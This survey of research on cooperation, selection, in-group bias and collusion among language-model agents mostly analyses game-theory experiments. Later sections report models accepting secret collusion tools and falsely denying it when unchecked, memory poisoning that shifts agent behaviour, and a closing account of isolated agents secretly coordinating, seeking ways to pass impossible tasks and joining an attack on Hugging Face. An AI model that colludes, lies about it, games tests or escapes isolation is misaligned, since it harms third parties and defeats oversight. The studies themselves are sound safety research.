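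To test reputation, Jung and colleagues had agents play single rounds with strangers. They varied the stranger's public score and, separately, whether the agent's own choice would be public. This distinguishes responding to others' reputations from protecting one's own, two abilities that an overall cooperation rate combines. A third test put five agents in a society where each pair played ten rounds at a time, and none, two or all of the agents were told to keep cooperating after a partner defected. Jung and colleagues call this test group dynamics, but it does not test group selection because no groups compete.

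### How the stated goal changes behaviour

Findings seem to conflict on whether reasoning makes models less cooperative. Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models contributed less, while Zhu and colleagues found that they cooperated as much as other models when cooperating benefited them. In the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash performed about as well with reasoning as without it.

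Much of the difference probably comes from whether the prompts gave agents a goal. Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave agents no goal, so each model had to supply its own. Older chat models often talked about raising the group's earnings, while o1-mini talked about maximising its own. The other two studies told every agent to maximise its own payoff, which made such differences less likely.

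In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in a single public goods game when the prompt told it to maximise its own points. In the sanctions experiment, which had repeated rounds and a prompt with no stated goal, it contributed an average of 13.7 out of 20 tokens and never gave 5 or fewer. It contributed more there even though each contributed unit returned less to its owner, about 0.23 in a full group of seven compared with 0.5 in the single game. The repeated rounds and possible rewards may also have mattered, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt.

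Jung and colleagues tested the effect of prompt wording more directly and found that a short reminder to maximise total payoff across all rounds made several reasoning models cooperate more with partners that cooperated. These models could reciprocate, but without the reminder they focused on the current round. The prompts in *CoopEval* already included an instruction to maximise the total, which may help explain why its reasoning models did well in repeated games.

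A language model can recognise a game without being told its name. Tewolde and colleagues removed the games' names and called the moves A0 and A1, yet in one response Gemini 3 Flash identified the prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs alone. An agent negotiating for a customer would rarely have a payoff table, and would have to work out for itself that it faced a social dilemma.

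## What selection does to populations of language-model agents

When users switch to agents that earn more, a population can change even if no single agent does. In *CoopEval*, this kind of selection drove out the few cooperative agents when no mechanism supported them. Other researchers have applied selection to prompts, user instructions and model-written strategies.

### How users copy each other

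Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users. Each user picked one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and gave it either a collective or a selfish instruction. The models had written 512 strategies for each instruction in each game, first in words and then as code. The code played the game without calling the model between rounds.

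Each game lasts 20 rounds, and agents see how many others cooperated but not which ones:

- **Public goods game.** Each player keeps 1 point or contributes it. Contributions double, and all players share them equally.
- **Collective-risk game.** Each player keeps 1 point or contributes it. Everyone gets 2 points if at least half of the players contribute.
- **Shared-resource game.** Players harvest from a stock that regrows, and each takes either a modest amount or twice as much. If everyone takes the larger amount from a full stock, nothing is left for later rounds.

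A generation has four steps:

1. The simulation forms random groups until every user's agent has played four games. An agent's score F is its total reward, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest).
2. Each user i looks at one other user j, chosen at random, and copies j's model and instruction with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(Fj − Fi))). The number β sets the strength of selection and is 1 in the main experiment.
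3. Each user's model and instruction each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random.
4. Users whose model or instruction has changed receive a new strategy from the matching set.

Selection is gentle when β is 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, a peer who is 0.1 ahead 52.5% of the time, and a peer with the largest possible lead 73% of the time. Small advantages can still add up over each run's 2,000 generations.

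### Groups of four and groups of 64

The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0% when a group earns the lowest total possible and 100% when it earns the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective instructions, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective instructions, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
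| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Cooperation almost disappeared in the large groups. In the collective-risk game, a group of 64 scores 24% if nobody contributes, so a score of 23% means that groups hardly ever reached the threshold.

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why small groups did better in the public goods and shared-resource games. If half of all users give their agents collective instructions, one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of collective agents, while practically no group of 64 will. These all-collective groups may earn so much that collective instructions spread, even though collective agents do worse than selfish ones in mixed groups.

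### Is it group selection?

In the Traulsen-Nowak model, groups persist, split and replace one another. Groups do not reproduce here, because the simulation constantly draws new ones at random and users copy individuals from the whole population.

When groups form at random, selection cannot favour agents that contribute regardless of what the others do. In a four-player public goods game where a contributor gets back half of each point it gives, contributors and free riders meet the same mix of partners on average. Contributors therefore earn half a point less per round, even if a few groups happen to do well. Collective strategies can gain only if they respond to how others behave.

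Many of the agents' strategies do respond to how many others contribute. In the public goods game, Gemini's typical collective strategy was close to contributing only if all three other players had just contributed, while the other two models' typical strategies were closer to contributing if at least one had. Because of this reciprocity, a selfish agent in a group of four can lose later contributions by free riding. In a group of 64, one agent barely changes the number of contributors that the others respond to.

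Two further tests by Willis and colleagues also count against group selection. Increasing the number of games per generation from four to 16 should have diluted the effect of lucky groups, but the results hardly changed. They also varied the strength of selection. With groups of four, collective instructions ended up with these shares:

| Strength of selection (β) | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
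|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 26% | 61% |
| 1 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| 4 | 18% | 24% | 12% |

If users copied each other regardless of score, the share of collective instructions would average 50%, because random changes would be as likely to raise it as to lower it. Selection in the main experiment therefore worked against these instructions in two of the three games, though less strongly than in large groups. In every game, their share was lower under the strongest selection than under the weakest, whereas it should have been higher if group selection favoured them.

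Welfare in the shared-resource game still rose to 94% at the strongest setting. At that setting, 87% of users had chosen Gemini with a selfish instruction, and Gemini's selfish strategies manage the resource well in groups of four. So a user's instruction is a poor predictor of how the agent will treat others.

A better test would keep groups of four but give each group as nearly as possible the same mix of collective and selfish agents. This would remove most of the differences between groups without changing the strategies or group size. If collective instructions stayed as common as before, group selection would not be the explanation. The private return on contributing also falls from 0.5 points in a group of four to 0.03 in a group of 64. Another control would keep it at 0.5 by raising the multiplier from 2 to 32 in the large groups.

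*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Luis Celiktemel and seven colleagues compared individual and group selection. Prompts that evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, while group selection kept them prosocial. This suggests that group selection can work on language-model agents if someone deliberately sets it up.

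### Doing better than the neighbours

Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six players and varied the size of the population instead. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of 120, there is a known risk that everyone loses whatever they have left. An equal share of the target is 20 units.

All six players face the same outcome, so a player that contributes less than the others ends up with more on average, unless a loss is certain. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen agent lowered its own payoff too, but it lowered the others' payoffs slightly more.

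Huynh and colleagues used these results to simulate selection among five models. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen. With this selection, groups facing a 90% risk of loss reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the models were equally likely. When the simulation drew groups at random from a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred once the population reached seven or eight agents.

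A likely reason is that an agent in a single group can get ahead by harming everyone else, as in the theory of hostility between a few rival groups. In a larger population, it also competes with agents in groups it has not harmed. However, the result did not hold under weak selection or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the candidate models. An operator that ranks agents only against their teammates could still reward them for harming those teammates.

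In Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, imitating successful peers also did little to help agents that fished a shared lake. The agents had to work out how their fishing affected future catches. Runs ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed. They lasted 16.2 rounds on average when agents could neither imitate each other nor vote on a shared rule, 17.6 with imitation alone and 27.1 with voting alone. The reported averages imply about 23 rounds with both, so adding imitation to voting seems to have shortened the runs. One possible reason is that agents copied whoever had recently caught the most, although heavy fishing would later empty the lake.

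### Selection or biased rewriting?

Willis and colleagues fixed all the strategies before selection began. In the earlier *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents wrote new strategies in every generation. Twelve agents, all using the same model, played a version of the donation game in which donors chose how much to give and recipients got double that amount. No pair met twice, but donors could see how the recipient had behaved in its last turn as a donor, and how its partner in that turn had behaved before then. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most points survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions.

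Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative in three of five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no clear trend, and GPT-4o agents became less cooperative in all five runs. Small initial differences may have mattered, since Claude's average first-generation gift was 50% to 54% of a donor's points in the three successful runs and 44% and 47% in the other two. All three models are old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

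Selection may not have caused these trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so giving could have risen or fallen even if survival had been random. In the Price equation, such a change would count as transmission rather than selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design cannot rule out this explanation.

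*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem by adding a condition without selection. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different system prompts, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other charged 1 unit for each token of text they produced but did not penalise mistakes. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

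In the neutral condition, no money changed hands. Two random agents left in each round, and their replacements got rewritten prompts from random parents. Any consistent change would then come from the rewriting itself. The averages over ten runs were:

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
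| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but they were large enough to affect the comparison. The market with fines improved accuracy by 57 percentage points from its starting point, but by only 27 relative to the neutral condition. Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute this gain to selection, along with both declines in the market that charged for tokens, but not the rise in token use under fines.

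Accuracy collapsed in the second market because the model makes more mistakes when it writes out less of its reasoning. No agent was trying to cheat customers. The agents did not know how the market paid them, received no feedback and had no memory. Selection for cheap answers alone spread the prompts that told agents to skip their reasoning.

### When partners can retaliate

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) also avoided biased rewriting by fixing the strategies in advance. The experiment repeated the method of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles. Populations of 12 agents, all using strategies from the same model, then played 1,000-round prisoner's dilemmas. Higher-scoring attitudes spread until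 one had taken over the population.

Without selection, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its initial share. This makes it easy to see what selection did in the 12 combinations of model and prompt style:

| Starting population | Aggressive takeovers without selection | Aggressive takeovers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 2% to 27% |
| Equal shares, with mistakes | 33% | 14% to 40% |
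| Two thirds aggressive | 67% | 12% to 65% |
| Two thirds aggressive, with mistakes | 67% | 52% to 77% |

Cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the 12 combinations with equal shares and no mistakes, and neutral strategies narrowly beat them in the other two. Because neutral strategies cooperated almost as readily, the low rate of aggressive takeovers is the clearer result. Aggressive strategies did better in every combination when 10% of moves went wrong. Mistakes damage tit-for-tat in a similar way. The often-quoted extreme of 77% comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash in a population that was already two thirds aggressive and made mistakes.

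Prompt style could matter as much as the choice of model. When the population started with an aggressive majority and agents made no mistakes, Claude's aggressive strategies took over in 12% of runs with the default prompt and 59% with a prompt that had Claude critique and revise its strategies. Revision had made the aggressive strategies better at earning points.

Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open why these populations did so much better than the large groups studied by Willis and colleagues, but the number of players in each game is a plausible reason. In a two-player game, an agent can withhold cooperation from the partner that defected. With the default prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies cooperated in 99% of moves with each other and 30% of moves with aggressive strategies. In a group of 64, withholding a contribution punishes cooperators as well as defectors.

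### Two teams in competition

Models of human evolution suggest that repeated meetings and competition between groups support cooperation better together than separately. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same effect in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with two teams of three agents. They compared a tournament without teams, one in which agents played only against the other team, and one in which agents played against both teammates and opponents. The share of cooperative moves was:

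| Model | No teams | Opponents only | Teammates and opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined tournament, and mainly with teammates. Phi-4 differed most in how it treated teammates and opponents, and Cogito differed least. Cogito also did worst on Tonini and Galke's questions about the game, so its cooperation may not have been strategic.

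The higher averages could come from cooperation between teammates, without competition making agents more cooperative in general. Six of the 15 matches in the combined tournament were between teammates, compared with none in the opponents-only tournament. If matches were equally long and Phi-4 still cooperated with opponents 13% of the time, cooperating with teammates 88% of the time would produce the whole rise to 43%. The two models also cooperated more in the first round, when agents did not know whom they faced, but this may be because the other agent could be a teammate, which was impossible in the opponents-only tournament.

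The agents' instructions differed too. When there were no teams, each agent's goal was the highest personal score. When agents played only against opponents, it was the highest team score, and in the combined tournament it was both. Tonini and Galke did not copy or replace any agents, so they tested how agents respond to being on a team, not whether selection favours teams that cooperate.

### Whether a harmful group could show up

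For selection to spread a group that prospers by harming others, its members have to gain from the harm, and something has to copy the members or the group. A study can detect this only if it also records what happens to the others:

| Study | What selection acts on | Whose losses the study could show |
|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | Each user's choice of model and instruction | Members of the same group |
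| Huynh and colleagues | Models | Members of the same group |
| Gupta and colleagues | Ideas that agents take from successful peers | Agents sharing the lake |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Individual agents and their strategies | Other agents in the population |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Individual prompts | Customers who get wrong answers |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Attitudes of individual agents | The other player |
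| Tonini and Galke | Nothing | The other team |

Most of these experiments can show an individual exploiting its partners, but not a group exploiting outsiders. Agents in the simulated market harmed customers but never interacted with one another, so they could not form a coalition. Tonini and Galke's teams did have outsiders to exploit, but the results omit team scores because agents could leave matches early and so played different numbers of rounds. The results therefore do not show whether the teams that most favoured their own members also earned the most.

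*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a society of hunter-gatherers in which agents can hunt together, share food, rob and fight, and their offspring inherit their moral type. Some agents care only about themselves and some only about relatives, treating everyone else as a means to an end. Reciprocal agents care about those who share their concern for others, and universal agents care about everyone. In some runs agents can see each other's types, which could serve as tags.

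Across 20 runs in four settings, the reciprocal and universal types survived most reliably and selfish agents did badly, although a family that robbed its neighbours could prosper in this world and leave more descendants. Zhou and colleagues assigned the moral types through prompts, so selection could act only on those types. Large prey also gives agents a reason to hunt together, and a different type might do better in a world where robbery yielded more than hunting.

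## Whom language-model agents favour and with whom they collude

Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel showed that people favour their own group even when an experimenter has formed the groups arbitrarily. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the same bias. Researchers have tested whether they have, whether agents cooperate more with agents like themselves, and whether agents join secret alliances when they can.

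### Meaningless labels

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) simulated 20 agents, ten in each of two groups with meaningless names, Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met a random partner and chose how to treat it. Every agent had a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5, and could see these scores when it acted. A compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, cooperating raised it by 0.20, criticism lowered it by 0.15, and a neutral reply left it unchanged. Agents could also gossip or offer an alliance.

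Lee used six small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and ran each 20 times under three conditions, which makes 360 runs. In one condition agents could not see their partners' groups, and in another they could. In the third, they could see the groups but could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of their own turns. The table shows agents' average trust in their own group minus their average trust in the other:

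| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, limited cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.003 | +0.100 | +0.062 |
| Falcon 3 10B | −0.002 | +0.046 | +0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.003 | +0.038 | +0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.002 | +0.033 | +0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.006 | +0.033 | +0.031 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.005 | +0.014 | 0.000 |

The near-zero results with hidden labels mainly serve as a check on the method, because an agent that cannot see its partner's group cannot favour it. When everyone's labels were visible, all six models favoured their own group. They still did so, though usually less strongly, when they saw only their own label and their current partner's.

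Agents gave outsiders neutral replies where they would have complimented an insider, but they hardly ever criticised outsiders or gossiped about them. In one run, a Qwen3 agent with a trust score of 0.50 for each of two partners greeted the outsider neutrally and, on the next turn, complimented the insider. Llama agents complimented insiders 11.9 percentage points more often than outsiders. Showing the labels changed how often they used any given action by at most 0.6 points, so an auditor who only counted actions would miss the favouritism and would need a log of who received each one.

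### How small preferences add up

Trust in Lee's simulation grows in both directions. When an agent compliments an insider, the insider's trust in it rises too, so a preference counts twice. In 500 turns an agent acts 25 times on average. It therefore approaches any particular agent about 1.3 times, and that agent approaches it equally often. For Llama, these 2.6 meetings should produce a gap in trust of about

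2.6 × 0.119 × 0.15 ≈ 0.046.

The actual gap was 0.033. The upper limit on trust probably explains part of the difference, since an agent already at 1 cannot gain more. If compliments raised only the giver's trust, the expected gap would be half as large. Lee also estimates that reciprocation roughly doubles the total. But Lee's rule of thumb, that each percentage point of difference in treatment adds about 0.012 to the gap, would give 0.14 for Llama, more than four times the actual figure.

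Because agents see their trust scores, an early difference could also change how they behave later, but most pairs met too rarely for that to matter much. The gap was still growing at turn 500, and Lee expects it to widen in longer runs. Under the update rule, however, it would probably close eventually, because almost nothing the agents did lowered trust, and everyone's trust in everyone would approach 1. A rule that let trust fade between meetings could keep the gap open indefinitely. The totals in the table therefore depend heavily on the rule, and the difference in how agents treated partners at each meeting is the more solid result.

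These agents also had nothing to gain from favouritism, because they earned no points and trust brought them no benefit. Their bias seems to come from training, and an operator might not expect it from agents with no stake in either group.

Every model showed less bias when agents had a limited budget for cooperation, but Lee did not test why. The limit may have removed some of the actions through which agents favoured insiders. OLMo agents had cooperated on 68% of their turns, but under the limit they cooperated on about 23% and were neutral on nearly all the rest, and their bias disappeared. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama agents hardly ever cooperated or offered alliances even without the limit. Under it, they complimented everyone more often, and the gap between insiders and outsiders fell to 5.3 points.

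The two groups also did not compete for anything. Each agent had its own budget, and its spending took nothing from other agents. The experiment therefore does not show whether agents become more hostile when one group's gain is the other's loss, as the models of parochial altruism predict.

### Whose answers agents believe

Favouritism can also affect what agents accept as true. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave each agent a description of a person to play. The agent answered a question alone, heard two peers argue for different wrong answers, and then answered again. Agents that were right at first switched more often to the wrong answer of the peer whose description resembled their own than to the other peer's. This difference grew with the resemblance and almost vanished when the researchers hid the descriptions.

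In another test, where one peer had the correct answer, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored it when it came from a dissimilar peer. If agents weigh reports about each other's conduct in the same way, they could give more weight to an insider's false accusation than to an outsider's true one, which would make it easier for a small ring to protect its members' reputations.

### When the other group is human

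*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's bias depends on what it believes about the other group. In the experiment, 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns. In one version, column 1 gives an insider 18 points and an outsider 6, column 7 gives both 12, and later columns favour the outsider. Agents never gave points to themselves, and recipients did not know who had made the choice, so nobody could repay a favour.

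When both recipients came from the same group, agents chose close to column 7 on average. The table shows their average choice when one recipient was an insider and the other an outsider. Lower numbers mean more favouritism:

| What favouring the insider does to the outsider | Other group are agents | Other group supposedly human | Supposedly human, but agents' beliefs altered |
|---|---|---|---|
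| Takes about twice what the insider gains | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 |
| Takes about the same amount | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 |
| Takes about half as much | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 |

Agents favoured their own group over other agents but not over a group they took to be human. The bias came back when the researchers planted text in the agents' stored profiles and memories to make the agents doubt that any real people were involved. A filter that rewrote unverifiable identity claims before agents stored them brought the choices back to about column 7.

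The bias was strongest in the version shown in the last row. In that row, the two recipients get 5 points in total in column 1 and −4 in column 7, so a preference for higher totals may have contributed. Such a preference does not explain the bias in the middle row, where nearly every column has the same total.

No people took part, so the planted belief was true. The experiment shows that agents treat a partner differently depending on what they believe it is, not that they would harm a real person. But agents on a trading platform mostly deal with other agents. If they are fair only to partners they believe are human, they may still favour their own side against agents that represent people, and those people would bear the loss.

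### "My copy will choose as I do"

A shared label gives an agent no logical reason to help its partner, but real similarity might. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma after reading a score for how similar they were to the other player. Each model made ten decisions at each of eleven scores from 0% to 100%:

- **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B** always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
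- **GPT-5.4 mini** always defected.
- **Claude Haiku 4.5** cooperated most at a score of 80%, in seven of ten decisions. Above that, its cooperation fell back to zero.
- **GPT-4o** mixed the two moves at every score.

Without a score, all the models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as in *CoopEval*. The models that cooperated at high scores mostly cited their own payoff as the reason, and seldom the common good. They made the evidential argument that a similar partner will probably make the same choice.

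Let b be the chance that the partner makes the same choice. Models that worked out the odds usually assumed that a partner which did not match them would defect. With the payoffs from *CoopEval*, cooperating then earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if b is above 1/2. A few models assumed instead that such a partner would do the opposite of whatever they did. Defecting then earns

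b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b,

and cooperating is better only if b is above 3/4. Together the two assumptions roughly account for where most of the models switched.

Kundu and colleagues generalise the idea into a new kind of equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy if each of the others makes the same change with probability b. This is a Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and when b is 1 the agents must settle on the shared strategy that is best for all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, full cooperation is the only equilibrium once b exceeds 1/2. The models followed this theory less closely in the public goods game, where they had much more difficulty cooperating.

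Causal decision theorists reject this argument, because neither agent's choice causes the other's. On their view, similarity is only evidence to a defector that its partner will probably defect too. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason like this, even when the score was 100%. Defenders of cooperation can reply that it is a mistake to treat two agents' decisions as separate when both agents run the same program on the same input. Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models leaned more towards evidential decision theory.

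The defence gets weaker as the agents become less alike. Two models may give the same answer to 95% of test questions and still choose differently in a prisoner's dilemma. The score an agent reads is therefore not the same as b, and treating it as b can be a serious mistake.

### Scores that mean nothing

The models often treated the score as b. When Kundu and colleagues told five of them which test a score supposedly came from, the source made little difference. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma identified those scores as noise, but when the score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25% of decisions and Gemma in about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. People can be similarly suggestible, since they tend to be more helpful to strangers who share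 their birthday.

The researchers then measured how similar the five models were. When the similarity scores came from how often two models agreed on moral dilemmas, the average payoff was 1.73, where full cooperation would give 2 and mutual defection 1. With the same models and game, the average was 1.02 when the scores came from a very difficult exam on which the models' answers differed. That exam-based average rose to 1.62 when the models judged their own similarity after reading one another's answers and explanations. Whoever chooses the test, or can persuade other agents that they are alike, could therefore influence which agents cooperate.

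The study did not test whether similar agents would shut out dissimilar ones. Its agents did not choose between partners, and nearly all the models defect when they know nothing about similarity, so a low similarity score did not deprive any agent of help. It might do so on a platform where agents already cooperate for some other reason.

Similarity could also hurt customers. Sellers X and Y, who signed a contract to keep their prices high, earned 4 each at the low price and 6 each at the high one, and a seller that charged the high price alone earned nothing. Suppose they have no contract and both charge the low price, but are similar enough that each expects the other to match a switch to the high price with probability b. Switching then earns 6b on average, which is more than 4 if b is above 2/3, so both sellers would have reason to switch. Customers would then pay more, even though the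 sellers had made no agreement and exchanged no messages or threats. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against users or third parties, but their experiments did not include a market.

### Offers of a secret advantage

In experiments on collusion, researchers may instruct agents to form a coalition, offer them the means to collude, or only create an opportunity. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents the means. The agents played in groups of four, either at Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, or at a version of Cleanup, the game of picking apples and cleaning a river.

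One agent was offered a tool to share with a partner of its choice. The tool was either a private message channel or a series of strategic hints, and the standard offer described it as secret and unfair to the other players. Both the agent and its chosen partner could refuse without penalty.

Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. But when the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, and Qwen accepted them 58% and 90% of the time. Four newer models also responded strongly to the wording. Each figure comes from 50 offers:

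| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, "unfair" | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Zeng and Rudzicz count every acceptance as undesirable, which is easiest to defend when the offer says that the tool is unfair. An agent that reads a neutral offer may think the tool is an ordinary part of the game, although it still knows that only two players will have it. But the neutral offers are probably more realistic, because someone who wants an agent to help cheat others is unlikely to call the plan unfair.

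Willingness to collude did not always produce an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time, but in 97% of cases it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude always declined. Only 3% of the offers led to an alliance. Mixing models may therefore offer some protection, at least until the willing ones learn which other models will accept.

Some models also hid their collusion. When asked to report whether they had accepted a collusive tool, the four newer models falsely denied it in 72 of 456 reports, nearly always when the observer could not check the record. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time the observer could not check, and often also denied accepting tools that were fair to everyone. Claude Opus 5 never made a false denial. A platform that relies on agents to declare their alliances would miss some of them.

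### What the alliances did

Only four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, went on to play with the tools. In Liar's Bar, a player who suspects a bluff can challenge it. Agents with a private channel cut their challenge rate from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. About 80% of their messages revealed their cards, and 74% contained a promise not to challenge the partner. This is a form of direct reciprocity, since each partner's bluffs are safe only while the other keeps its promise.

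In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance largely stopped gaining points. Equality, where 1 means all players have the same total, was 0.94 without a tool, 0.79 with hints and 0.67 with a private channel.

The agents wrote the channel's messages themselves, but the hints were instructions to partners in Liar's Bar not to challenge one another and to target the other players. The experimenters were therefore partly responsible for collusion through the hints.

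### An opportunity without an instruction

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied agents meant to work as one team, for instance by dividing up software tasks. In some runs, two agents had a private channel but no instruction to collude. In others, they had the channel and were told to maximise their own joint reward. The researchers checked whether the pair's advantage over its teammates was larger than in runs without the channel. They also had a language model rate the agents' messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

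| Number of models, out of 19 | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The pair gained an advantage | 11 | 15 |
| The collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 | 15 |

If the channel had no effect, chance would give the pair an advantage in about half the models, so 11 out of 19 is weak evidence. On average, the channel alone brought no reliable advantage. It raised the collusion rating by 0.51 points, but a rise that small may partly reflect ordinary teamwork, such as two agents agreeing not to take the same task. In a larger test of GPT-4.1 mini, the pair gained an advantage, but Nakamura and colleagues had picked that model because its first result was high.

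Language-model agents can form harmful coalitions when instructed to, and many will accept an unfair advantage if offered one. These experiments provide much less evidence that agents start such coalitions unprompted. But members of a cooperative team have little reason to turn on one another, whereas competing sellers gain from high prices even if nobody suggests colluding.

In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer showed that language models can collude on prices, as economists had already shown for algorithms that learn by trial and error. Zeng and Rudzicz also point to experiments in which language-model agents divided up markets and in which sellers coordinated in auctions.

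### Warnings, fines and monitoring

Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether warnings would deter agents. When the offer mentioned ethical concerns about the tool, the larger models accepted it at most 16% of the time, but three of the small ones accepted it 55% to 100% of the time. Adding a warning about penalties, such as losing points or disqualification, lowered those three models' rates to between 33% and 65%. Mixtral, by contrast, refused the hints when the offer mentioned only ethical concerns but accepted them 52% of the time when it also mentioned penalties.

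Nobody carried out these threats, so the results show how models respond to a stated rule, not whether enforcement would break up an alliance. A fine would have to be large to deter collusion. In Liar's Bar, the private channel gained each member about 21.5 points a game. If an operator caught the alliance in one game out of ten, the fine would have to exceed 215 points to make colluding unprofitable, which is more than an honest player earned in 20 games.

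An operator may do better to interfere with the means of collusion. Nakamura and colleagues report that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims before others relied on them both significantly reduced collusion. Neither safeguard would catch two similar sellers that reached a high price without exchanging a message or making a false claim. The operator would have to monitor prices to detect that.

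## What has been observed among working AI agents and in markets

In an experiment, researchers decide who meets whom and what each agent can gain, whereas nobody controls these things when agents and pricing software are at work. Observing these systems at work can reveal unplanned cooperation and harm to people whom an experiment would have left out. But several mechanisms may operate at once, and nobody can rerun events with one of them switched off.

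### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each was supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 of the agents went far beyond their assigned tasks and took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face.

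Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for a general method of getting a passing score anyway. Such a method would have been a public good, so in theory each agent should have left the search to others. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free riding, although agents preferred work that also helped with their own task.

The agents divided up the work. The agent that started the message board later passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. While the newcomer was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

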